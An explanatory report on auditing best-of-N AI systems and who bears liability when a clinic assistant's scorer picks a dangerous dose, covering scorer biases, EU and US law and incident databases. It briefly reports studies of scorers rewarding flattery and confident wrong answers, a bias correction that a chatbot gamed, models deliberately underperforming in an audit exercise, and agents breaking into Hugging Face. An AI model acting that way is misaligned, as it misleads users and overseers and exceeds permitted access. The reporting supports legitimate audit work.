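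D might want another AI model to do the pharmacist's job. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested a setup in which one model judged test questions containing a misleading cue and a second model reviewed its reasoning. When a user hinted at an answer, the first model alone was right 65.5% of the time. Accuracy rose to 89% with GLM-5 as the reviewer, but was 64% with GPT-4o. Kimi-K2.5 was 87.5% accurate when it answered alone and faced appeals to majority opinion, but reached only 40% as a reviewer. D should therefore check an AI labeler against the pharmacist on the same dose questions before relying on it.

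An auditor can test several values of N without generating new answers each time. The robot researchers saved 75 candidates per decision and applied their rule to the first N of them. Wachi and colleagues did something similar, and averaged over 100 random orderings so that the result did not depend on which answers came first. An auditor can also reuse the saved answers for the scorer swap.

The audit is harder to repeat after an update if nobody knows what has changed. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that two versions of a generator assign to possible next words in ordinary text, and lists the words that the newer version favors more. On models with planted biases, one pass found words related to about a third of the biases. Testers could use the list to decide where to look first, but they would still need to run the full test because the method can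 miss most biases.

### Who can run each step

| Step | G | S | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample candidates | Yes, but without D's instructions | Only from generators it can use | Yes |
| Label harmful answers | Yes, with a pharmacist | Yes, with a pharmacist | Yes, with a pharmacist |
| Test the filter | No | No | Yes |
| Compare scores | Only with a scorer it can use | Yes, on its own sample | Yes, if it receives the scores |
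| Test at the real N | Only if D discloses N | Only if D discloses N | Yes |
| Swap the scorer | Only among scorers it can use | Yes, against public rivals | Yes |
| Repeat after updates | For its own model | For its own scorer | Yes, if G and S announce updates |

D can do almost all of the audit if it receives the rejected answers and their scores. If a gateway returns only the winning answer, D can measure how often the assistant fails but cannot compare scores or repeat the choice with another scorer. D should ask for the rejected answers and scores before it signs the contract.

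G and S can still run useful tests alone. G can measure how often its model gives dangerous advice and publish the results by topic. S can rank answers from a few public generators and have a pharmacist read the top-ranked ones. But neither can test D's filter or instructions unless D shares them. Patients' questions contain health information, so D may have to write realistic questions for its suppliers instead of sending real ones.

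### Biases that testers already know about

S could build on published tests. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five scorers, including the top one on a leading public ranking. To measure length bias, it compared a wrong answer to each school math problem with two correct ones, a short one averaging 171 words and a padded one averaging 477. A scorer that measured only correctness would rank both correct answers above the wrong one equally often. The oldest scorer favored the padded answers. Several newer ones, trained on data meant to remove that preference, had the opposite fault and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

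In another test, the researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of answers. When they added it to correct answers, the scorers' accuracy at choosing them over wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6%. All five scorers also gave a wrong answer a higher score when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged. This bias should worry a clinic most, because safe advice on painkillers often includes some doubt and a suggestion to ask a pharmacist.

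To test for flattery, Fein and colleagues took questions that a scorer got right on its own and had the user suggest a wrong answer. The scorers then favored the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. They also favored answers in certain positions on a list and, more weakly, answers written in the style of particular language models. If a tool draws candidates from several companies' models, its scorer might therefore favor one company's candidates for their style.

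*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports a similar pattern for single questions in English. Scorers favored length, heavy structure, jargon, vagueness and flattery more than people did.

### Corrections that move the problem

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, retraining the scorer on pairs of answers that differ in one of these features reduced the mismatch with people's preferences while preserving the scorer's general ability. Fein and colleagues used a method that takes less computation. They found the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes, for example, long answers from short ones, and removed it before the scorer calculated its score. This reduced the length, hedging and position biases, though not equally in every scorer. Average accuracy on a general benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3% when they made all the corrections together. In a best-of-64 test on new math problems, the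 length correction raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method worked poorly for flattery, because removing the scorer's tendency to agree with users who were wrong also made it agree less with users who were right.

In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) decide separately for each set of questions which biases to correct. Five scorers were tested on human choices that conflict with superficial style. Before correction, they agreed with people only 32.8% of the time on average, well below the 50% expected by chance. The correction raised agreement to 50.8%, a large gain but still no better than chance. In best-of-N tests with up to 256 candidates, a corrected scorer chose less wordy answers of about the same quality.

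A correction can also be too strong. One length adjustment that Shinoda and colleagues tested raised a scorer's accuracy from 49.8% to 80.1% on questions where the more polished answer was wrong. It also cut accuracy from 88.4% to 59.6% on questions where the more polished answer was right. Their own method, which resets fewer than 2% of the scorer's artificial neurons, barely changed this scorer's results on either set.

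More seriously for auditors, a correction can pass its test by moving the bias to another feature. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small chatbot with a scorer that subtracted points for length. The chatbot's answers shortened from an average of 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so an auditor who used only that test and a word count would have approved the correction.

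Lamparth and colleagues prove that auditors cannot determine whether a correction for a scorer's bias will work if they test the scorer only on a fixed set of answers. Their example keeps the scorer, the correction and the audit data the same but uses four different generators. The correction succeeds completely with one generator, improves answers but shifts some of the bias elsewhere with another, and makes answers worse with the other two. Auditors cannot tell these cases apart using any statistic from the fixed set, even if they know the true quality of every answer in it. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on corrections and found that none reported enough evidence to establish that a bias had been removed rather than shifted elsewhere.

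Their remedy, which is close to the combined audit, is to run the corrected scorer with at least two generators of different origins, under best-of-N or brief training, and track at least length, confidence and flattery. S could do this without knowing its customers. The test could still miss a shift toward something nobody measured, such as leaving out warnings about kidney disease, so D's pharmacist would have to check for that.

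### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act has some of the broadest audit rules for ranking systems, covering online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, each company must assess at least once a year how its service contributes to serious risks, including those to public health and children. It must consider the design of its recommender systems, which choose and order what users see. Article 37 also requires the company to pay for a yearly audit by an independent firm.

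The audit firm is entitled to all data relevant to its work, and the platform must answer its questions. An auditor can therefore ask to see posts that a feed ranked too low to display, along with their scores. But the Act does not require every auditor to examine those records, nor does it specifically require platforms to keep them. An auditor could judge a company's risk assessment adequate without ever replaying a ranking.

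The clinic's assistant is far too small for these rules to apply. Even for a company that is big enough, the audit checks whether it meets its duties under the Act. Those duties include assessing and reducing risks, but they don't set a maximum rate of harmful recommendations.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is much narrower but requires auditors to measure bias numerically. An employer may not use an automated tool to substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants that it uses the tool.

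For a tool that scores people, the auditor finds the median score and calculates what share of each group scored above it. A group's impact ratio is its share divided by the highest share of any group. If a tool scores 200 men and 200 women, and 120 of the men and 80 of the women score above the median, the shares are 60% and 40%, and the impact ratio for women is 40/60, or about 0.67. The law sets no pass mark, but under a long-standing federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The auditor must calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law does not require them for age or disability, both of which feature in Derek Mobley's complaint against Workday.

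Here the auditor does use the scores of people the employer rejected. However, the median reveals little about the top of a ranking. If 100 men and 100 women score above it, the ratio is a perfect 1, even if the ten highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only those ten. An accurate scorer can choose dangerous answers for the same reason. If the tool writes 16 assessments of each applicant and shows the employer one, the law does not require the auditor to look at the other 15.

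Few employers seem to have published anything. For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because an employer can decide that its tool does not assist decisions enough for the law to apply, and outsiders cannot easily check. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller criticized the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

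### The auditors that six US companies agreed to hire

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and also covers protections against AI systems gaining access they should not have (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) wrote that part of its message was that the companies should police themselves.

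The dates came in December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. By December 31, each company is to hire an outside auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

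None of these commitments gives an auditor the right to see rejected candidates or their scores, so access will depend on what each company agrees to. Auditors could be in a strong position where one company owns the generator, the filter and the scorer, because no supplier could refuse to cooperate. But if G signed the accord and its auditor tested only G's model, D would not learn from the results how S's scorer ranks that model's answers. By contrast, the outside reviewer in Meta's housing-ad settlement had to check what the delivery system actually did.

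### Paperwork, missed faults and later changes

Critics worry that audits only certify paperwork. D could have a written risk policy, trained staff and a signed approval for every release, and an auditor could verify all of it while the scorer kept favoring dangerous doses. The audited company usually pays the auditor, who may therefore avoid questions whose answers the company would dislike.

A published audit report could give the versions of the generator and scorer, the number of test questions, the number of candidates per question (N), the rate of harmful outputs and the random-choice baseline, so that a second auditor could try to reproduce the result. Local Law 144 shows that a law can require a specific calculation, but also that a weak calculation and weak enforcement can leave the public knowing very little.

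Capable auditors can fail as well. Kocher and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams searched an AI model for signs of 52 hidden biases. Some teams failed even after tens of hours of work. In another exercise, a team had to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming and classified only one correctly. Finding a dangerous dose among answers to dose questions is easier, because the testers know what they are looking for. But finding no dangerous doses in answers about painkillers would be no evidence about whether the advice on insulin is faulty.

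An audit should cover only the combination that the auditor tested and lapse when D changes it. Suppose D passes its audit in January, using 16 draws, and raises N to 64 in June. With the scorer from the earlier example, where 40 dangerous answers and 5 safe ones per 10,000 scored above 9, the minimum risk would rise from about 6% to 22%. A yearly schedule like New York's would not require another audit until the following January. D can rerun the test questions automatically after each change, so the pharmacist has to read only the new answers, starting with those that score highest.

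### What an audit should count for in court

American courts generally treat compliance with safety rules as evidence of care but not as a complete defense. An audit that D chose to commission should give D no more protection than that. Its weight should depend on how closely the test matched the product that hurt the patient. A clean result is good evidence that D took care if the auditor ran 16 draws with the same generator, filter and scorer and had a pharmacist read the answers. It is almost no evidence of care if the auditor tested only S's scorer on a public benchmark.

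Skipping an audit that the law requires can be negligence in itself, if lawmakers meant the requirement to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm that occurred. That rule would not help the clinic's patient, because New York's law concerns hiring and the EU's audit rules cover only very large services. She would have to argue that a reasonably careful company would have run the test anyway.

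D could reply that hardly anyone in its business runs combined audits, but the usual answer is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 US appeals court decision. Two tugboats lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held these owners liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

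Courts often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent, a test Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947 in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. Suppose the assistant answers 200 questions like the patient's each year, and selection raises the rate of dangerous answers from 0.6% to 6%, which adds about 11 dangerous answers a year. If one in ten of those leads to a $100,000 injury, the expected loss is around $110,000 a year, and D would have a hard time defending its decision to skip the audit to save $30,000.

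The patient would also have to show that the audit would have found the fault. If the assistant failed in 6% of batches, a test of 100 batches would almost certainly have found it. If it failed in only one batch in 10,000, the same test would almost certainly have missed it, and D's decision to skip the audit would probably not have caused her injury.

Courts should count a missing audit against D when the test was affordable and likely to work. Otherwise D would be safer in court if it never ran the audit. The same applies to S and G for tests each could have run alone. S should not be accountable for an N that D never disclosed, but S could have checked whether its scorer favors confident wrong doses before selling it to anyone in medicine.

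## What an injured person can prove in court

The clinic's patient has only the answer she was shown, if she saved it. She doesn't have the other 15 candidates, their scores or the filter's decisions. She doesn't know which versions of G's model and S's scorer were running that evening, and she may not realize that the assistant generated more than one answer.

She can still collect some evidence on her own. Her lawyer can ask the assistant the same question 300 times and have a pharmacist read the replies. At a failure rate of 9%, about 27 would be dangerous. That would be good evidence that the assistant is unsafe, but it would not show whether the generator or the selector was at fault. The test also depends on D not having changed the assistant, and D may have repaired it the morning after she went into hospital.

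### The records a replay needs

An investigator who wants to re-run her case with one part changed needs these records:

| Record | Why it matters | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Her question, D's instructions and any medical history D's system added | The generator has to receive the same text | D |
| All 16 candidates, in order | Another scorer has to rank the same answers, and the order may settle a tie | D or a gateway company |
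| The filter's decision on each one | The scorer never saw the answers that the filter rejected | D |
| The score of each accepted candidate | The replay should reproduce the original choice before anyone changes a part | D or S |
| N, the selection rule and any bonus or minimum score | A bonus for short answers could be the real cause | D |
| Exact versions and settings of the generator, filter and scorer | A later version may behave differently | G, S and D |

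The saved candidates and the old versions can partly substitute for each other. If D kept the 16 answers, the investigator can try other scorers on them even if G has retired the model that wrote them. If D deleted the answers but the old versions still run, the investigator can generate thousands of new batches for the same question, keep those in which a dangerous answer is picked, and check what a random pick from each would have produced.

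In the earlier example with the worst scorer, 1% of draws are dangerous and the filter catches nothing. When a dangerous answer wins, its batch contains about 1.08 dangerous answers on average, so a random pick from such a batch would be safe about 93% of the time. That is strong evidence against the scorer, even though nobody has seen the patient's own batch. If both the answers and the old versions are gone, she has much less evidence.

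### Why the records may not exist

Storing complete batches would cost D very little. Sixteen answers of 300 tokens each take up about 20 kilobytes, so at 10,000 questions a day, a year of batches comes to about 73 gigabytes. Storing that much would cost around $7 a month, even at ten cents per gigabyte.

Some AI systems produce far more data per request than others. A coding agent's candidates may each include hours of work, and a social network ranks many more posts than it shows. A company running one of these systems might save complete records for only a random 1% of requests. That sample is useful for audits, but an injured person would have only a one in 100 chance that it included her case.

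Privacy is a better reason for deleting records. The patient's question may reveal her kidney disease, and the rejected answers may repeat it. EU data protection law requires companies to limit the personal data they hold and to delete it when they no longer need it. But the same law has exceptions for data needed in legal claims, and D could encrypt the batches and restrict who can open them.

American courts have faced the conflict between preserving evidence and protecting users' privacy in the copyright lawsuits against OpenAI. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' privacy choices. The company's general duty to keep new logs ended that September.

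G and S will also want to protect their trade secrets, but a court's expert could replay the selection without S handing over its scorer. The expert would send the 16 saved answers to the scorer on S's own computers and get 16 scores back. If these match the scores D recorded on the evening of the injury, the expert can be fairly confident that S is running the same version and not a repaired one.

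Randomness matters most if D has deleted the batch, because D cannot count on G's model to write the same 16 answers again.

### Court-ordered disclosure in the EU

If the patient sues and presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the European Union's Product Liability Directive requires the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The answer she saved, her hospital records and the 300 test replies should meet that standard.

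The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets and other confidential information. It can protect them by restricting access to documents or hearings, so secrecy alone is not a reason to refuse the order. D can also ask for evidence, such as pharmacy records showing what the patient took.

According to the recitals (explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles) in the text published by the Council of the European Union (2024), disclosure can include new documents that the defendant creates by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. D might therefore have to turn its raw logs into a readable table of the 16 answers and their scores. Running a different scorer on those answers is more than compiling, so the patient would probably need a court-appointed expert to do the replay.

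These rules cover only evidence held by the defendant. National law determines whether she can get documents from a company she hasn't sued. If she sues only D, she may be unable to see S's test results. If she also sues S, she needs a plausible claim against S, and that claim may depend on scores that only D has.

An injured person has three years to sue, starting when she knew or should have known about the injury, the defect and the company that could be liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A company that deletes its batches of candidate outputs every month could destroy the evidence long before either deadline.

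### When a court must presume a defect

Normally the patient has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The Directive requires courts to presume some of these points in some cases.

If D kept the batch but fails to disclose it when required, the court must presume that the assistant was defective. The court must also presume this if the assistant broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the injury. The Council of the European Union's text gives an exploding glass bottle as an example of such a malfunction. A dose that would poison anybody might be equally obvious. A dose that is dangerous only for people with weak kidneys is a harder case, unless the patient had told the assistant about her weak kidneys.

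Once the injured person proves a defect, the court must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind "typically consistent" with that defect. An injury from too much painkiller is typical of an assistant that recommends too much, so this step should be easy.

The court must also presume a defect, causation or both if the patient shows that they are likely but, despite disclosure, faces excessive difficulties in proving them. According to the recitals, a court assessing those difficulties should consider whether the technology is complex, as machine learning is, and whether she would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. She has to argue that the difficulties are excessive but does not have to prove it.

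Suppose D discloses all 16 answers and their scores, but no expert can explain why S's scorer preferred the dangerous one. The patient could still rely on this presumption if a replay showed that the scorer was probably defective. Showing that a defect is probable is easier than meeting the usual standard of proof, which in many EU countries is a high degree of probability.

None of these rules clearly covers a company that never saved the batch and so cannot disclose it. The recitals allow a court to presume a defect when a product lacks legally required logging, but D's assistant may not yet be subject to any such requirement. In that case, D is better off not having saved the batch if it would have shown that the scorer was faulty. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring companies to keep the candidates and scores for systems that give medical advice.

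### How the companies could reply

A defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. D could show that the patient took three times the dose in the answer, or that another medicine caused her injury. With good records, D might also prove that the answer included a warning about kidney disease that her screenshot left out.

Showing that the other 15 answers were just as dangerous would help S, but it would not help D, because it would make the assistant look worse. A record showing that the other 15 were safe would help G.

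The patient does not have to settle the dispute between G and S to win against D, because D is liable either way. Against S, she must also establish that the scorer was defective and that this defect made the assistant defective. The presumptions cover a product's defect and the causal link from that defect to the damage. They do not expressly mention the step from a component's defect to a defect in the finished product, so S could argue that she must prove that step without the help of a presumption. A court might instead treat that step as part of the causal link.

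### Which countries had the rules in place

EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and at least four had done so by December 4. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia as finished by late summer. Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8 and the government published it on October 27, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

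Other countries were running late. Austria's justice ministry took comments on a draft until November 12, but Januschewsky found no government bill in parliament on December 4. A Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on January 1, 2027, more than three weeks after the deadline (Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026)). In late summer, Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

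A delay could hurt the patient because she generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and she might be able to claim compensation from a government that missed the deadline. Either route is harder than relying on a national law that already contains the new presumptions.

The national versions also differ on points that affect a replay. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) compares the drafts. Denmark's draft would expressly let courts order a defendant to produce newly compiled documents. Finland's would let courts decide only how existing evidence is presented, and would rule out fines to enforce such an order.

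In other ways Finland's proposal is better for claimants. It gives defendants no defense for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time. Finland and Sweden also word the "excessive difficulties" test less strictly, which could make the presumption easier to obtain. Reed Smith questions whether the Directive permits this wording, since the Directive generally forbids countries to give claimants more or less protection than it does.

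### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have applied to claims based on fault, such as negligence, without making companies strictly liable. It would have covered any damage that national law compensates, potentially including financial losses and discrimination, which the Product Liability Directive does not cover.

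Under the proposal, a court could have ordered a company to disclose or preserve evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing harm. An injured person could have asked the court for disclosure before suing if the company had already refused to provide the evidence. An early order could have stopped D from deleting the batch, but only if the clinic's assistant counted as high-risk.

The proposal would also have let courts presume that a company's fault caused an AI system's output. The claimant would first have had to show that the company broke a duty meant to prevent the damage, that the breach probably influenced the output, and that the output led to the damage. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if proving this causal link was excessively difficult.

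The presumption was well suited to best-of-N systems. Suppose a job applicant can show that an employer never tested its screening tool for age bias. Without the rejected assessments, the applicant may be unable to prove that testing would have changed which assessment the employer saw. The presumption would have helped the applicant establish that link. The clinic's patient would have gained less from it, because the Product Liability Directive already helps her prove causation and does not require her to prove fault.

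Members of the European Parliament argued on October 22, 2026 over whether to revive the withdrawn proposal. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and wanted AI companies to be liable like other manufacturers. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that she also wants a new law to cover the testing and development of AI.

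Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Kokalari also warned that European developers were falling behind American and Chinese competitors (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Commissioner Jozef Síkela said that the Commission had supported the directive, but national governments were reluctant and no agreement was likely soon. He added that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability.

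Soares reports that Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, answered the argument about existing rules in an earlier interview. In Benifei's view, fines under the Act can punish a company without compensating its victims, who still have trouble proving fault and causation. The disagreement does not completely follow party lines. Axel Voss, a German conservative, is among the members who see gaps in the current law, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

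Van Sparrentak's charger is a weak argument for bringing back the 2022 text, because the Product Liability Directive already makes manufacturers strictly liable when defective software injures someone. The case for a new law is stronger for financial losses, discrimination, and harm done while a company is still testing a system. A manufacturer can avoid liability under the directive by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. Stanciuc notes that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026.

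### Whether the AI Act requires D to keep rejected answers

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. The logs must help identify situations where the system may present a risk, support monitoring after launch, and let deployers follow how the system operates. Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

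The Act does not mention rejected candidates. It sets minimum contents for logs only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs need to include the input data only when a search finds a match.

A regulator could still argue that Article 12 covers the candidates and scores. A scorer that keeps ranking dangerous doses first is a risk, and investigators could not tell from a log of final answers alone which part was responsible. D could reply that recording the question, the answer shown and the software versions is enough to monitor the assistant. Both readings are reasonable, and technical standards could settle this by requiring logs to include all 16 answers.

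Even then, the duty would apply only to high-risk systems, and it has not yet taken effect. Six months is also short compared with the three years the patient has to sue. If she complains in the seventh month, D may already have lawfully deleted the batch.

### Discovery and destroyed evidence in the United States

In a US federal court, the patient could demand any relevant information that is not privileged, as long as the request is proportionate to the case. She could also subpoena documents from companies she has not sued. She could therefore sue D and still seek S's test results, which she might not be able to do in Europe. The federal rules also allow a party to test or sample electronic information, so she could ask the judge to allow a replay. The main obstacle is cost, especially for a small claim.

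D has to preserve the batch once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If D normally deletes batches after 30 days and the patient's lawyer writes on day 10, D must stop the deletion. If the letter arrives on day 40, D has probably done nothing wrong, unless the injury had already given it reason to expect a claim. Her lawyer should ask D, S and G to preserve their records as soon as possible, even before knowing which of them to sue.

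If D loses the records through carelessness after that duty begins, and nothing can replace them, a federal judge can order measures to offset the disadvantage to the patient. Tougher penalties require proof that D intended to deprive her of the evidence. The judge may then tell the jury to presume that the batch was unfavorable to D, or even decide the case against D. The EU's presumption against a defendant who fails to disclose evidence does not depend on intent.

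### When nobody knows who caused the harm

American courts have developed several rules for victims who cannot identify the wrongdoer. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiffs alleged that DES, a drug their mothers had taken to prevent miscarriage, had caused their cancers or other injuries. About 200 companies had made the drug, and the plaintiffs could not tell whose product their mothers had taken. The California Supreme Court allowed them to sue companies that together had made a substantial share of the drug, and each company would pay in proportion to its market share.

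Market-share liability does not fit the clinic case because G's model and S's scorer do different jobs, whereas DES from different companies was interchangeable. D also knows who supplied each one. G's share of the language-model market does not show whether its model was at fault here.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward Charles Summers, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury, and held both liable because neither could do so.

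G and S resemble the hunters in *Summers* in that each blames the other, but the cases differ in two ways. Only one hunter's shot hit Summers in the eye, whereas both companies contributed to what the patient saw, because G's model wrote the dangerous answer and S's scorer selected it. *Summers* also applies only when the plaintiff has shown that all the defendants were careless, and here it is uncertain whether either company was.

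*Summers* would fit a system that draws candidates from two companies' generators and keeps no record of which one produced the chosen answer. If both companies had carelessly released models that gave dangerous advice on painkillers, the patient would be in much the same position as Summers.

*Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) is the closest match for the clinic case. Joseph Ybarra went into the hospital to have his appendix removed and woke from the anesthetic with a shoulder injury that later partly paralyzed the muscles. He could not know which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him. The California Supreme Court allowed an inference of negligence against everyone who had controlled his body or the equipment that might have injured him, and called on them to explain what they had done.

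The clinic's patient also cannot see what happened, and the companies have the information she needs. *Ybarra* does not require her to show that only one of them caused the injury. Her main difficulty in relying on it is that the injury must be of a kind that ordinarily does not happen without negligence. G could argue that even a carefully trained model occasionally writes a dangerous answer.

Courts have also been reluctant to extend *Ybarra* far beyond teams that share responsibility for a patient, and G and S never undertook to care for this patient. Her argument would be stronger if both were running their software on their own servers when she was injured, because each would then have had some control over it. A company that had only published a scorer for download would have a strong objection.

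She would probably do better to use the same reasoning against D alone. D controlled the finished assistant, so a court could infer that D was careless without deciding which part failed. If software counts as a product, a similar rule in American product liability law would let a jury infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause. D could then bring G and S into the case to recover part of any damages, and each of the three would have a reason to produce records that put the blame on another.

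## What incident reports and databases record

Evidence from a lawsuit often stays with the parties, especially if they settle, so a clinic in another city that uses S's scorer might never hear about the patient. Incident databases collect reports of harm involving AI, partly so that other companies, researchers and governments can learn from them. To help establish who is responsible, a report would have to record the generator and the selector separately, but none of the three main collections has a field for this.

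### The three main collections

The AI Incident Database is a public archive run by a nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other public document, and editors use one or more of these to write a short record of the event. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the rules. Each record has separate fields for the developer, the deployer, the people harmed and the "implicated systems". A developer is anyone who built, trained or supplied the technology, and a deployer is anyone who selected, operated or used it.

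The developer field would list both G and S without showing that G's model wrote the answer and S's scorer ranked it. D and the clinic could both count as deployers. An editor could list the model and the scorer as implicated systems and explain their roles in the description. But descriptions usually run to about 500 characters, and editors may name a developer only if a source establishes its role. A news story about the patient would probably name the clinic and perhaps D, but it would mention S only if the reporter had found out about S's involvement.

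Editors also apply a version of the but-for test, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Because the test treats the system as a whole, editors can't use it to tell a bad generator from a bad scorer. Atherton and McGregor warn editors that calling a system "implicated" does not mean anyone has proved a technical defect or a breach of the law.

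The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026. A hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to harm. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort news events into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, then write a summary and fill in the other fields from three articles. Recent entries give the industry, the type of harm, the people affected, the system's task and how autonomously it worked. They have no field for the developer or the deployer, although the summary often names a company.

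This method can produce contradictions. In a November 2026 entry about a police warning in Hyderabad, the summary describes cyberattacks that have already led to significant financial fraud, but the explanation classifies the event as a hazard because no harm has occurred. The monitor also stops adding articles to an event after four days, and later coverage may be recorded as a separate event. This is a problem for anyone studying causes, because a company may need weeks to find out which part failed.

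The third collection reanalyzes the first. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes a tracker in which a language model classifies 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database by risk, cause and severity. One category is the "entity" that caused the harm, which the underlying classification defines as a human, an AI system or something else, so G's model and S's scorer would both count as AI. Another view, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, lists the "alleged entities" in each incident. The tracker relies on the original reports, so it can't identify a scorer they don't mention.

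### Looking for a best-of-N failure

The AI Incident Database contains ranking failures. Its first entry concerns unsuitable videos on YouTube Kids, and others cover defamatory autocomplete suggestions from Google and an Amazon recruiting tool that ranked women lower. Atherton and McGregor explicitly include a harmful ranking or recommendation as one way an AI system can be implicated.

The AI Incident Database has a separate scheme for labeling technical causes, called GMF (Goals, Methods and Failures). It has 16 incidents whose known goal was content recommendation and 15 whose known goal was automated content curation. The most common known failure, with 68 incidents, is "generalization failure", which roughly means that a model did badly on cases unlike its training data. That label would fit S's scorer if S had never trained it on medical text, but it would fit G's model equally well,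 so even a correct label would not settle who is accountable.

No entry in the three collections is known to document a best-of-N failure, in which a scorer chooses a harmful answer over a safe one from the same batch. This is weak evidence that such failures are rare, because journalists normally see only the answer that the user saw. If the clinic's patient gave her screenshot to a newspaper, the resulting entry would look like any other report of a chatbot giving bad advice.

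The database's rules also exclude some useful near misses. Atherton and McGregor treat an event as near harm if something outside the system prevented the injury, but usually not if a built-in safeguard worked as designed. Suppose S's scorer would have put a dangerous dose first 50 times in a month, and D's filter removed it each time. These cases normally wouldn't count, though together they would reveal a serious fault in the scorer. If the filter then failed once, the database would record only that failure.

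### A study of 499 incidents

For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) combined the AI Incident Database with a similar collection called AIAAIC and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. Two researchers labeled a random tenth of the incidents together as training, then labeled the rest separately and met to settle disagreements. For each incident, they recorded the type of output, up to two groups of people harmed, up to two harms and every failure that contributed.

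Problems with how people used the AI appeared in 301 incidents, or about 60%. Malicious use was the most common, with 198 incidents, many involving deepfakes. Problems from development and testing appeared in 118, including 56 in which a system stated something false as fact and 13 in which a safety feature failed. Design problems, mostly in the collection of training data, appeared in 112, and problems with how a company released or documented its system appeared in nine.

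Only nine incidents were labeled with physical harm, and most incidents hurt people who had not used the AI themselves. The clinic's patient would be unusual in both respects. Injuries like hers may be underreported, because a patient who takes a wrong dose may never connect her illness with a chatbot, whereas a deepfake of a politician attracts attention at once. Li and colleagues acknowledge that public reports probably overrepresent sensational or familiar harms.

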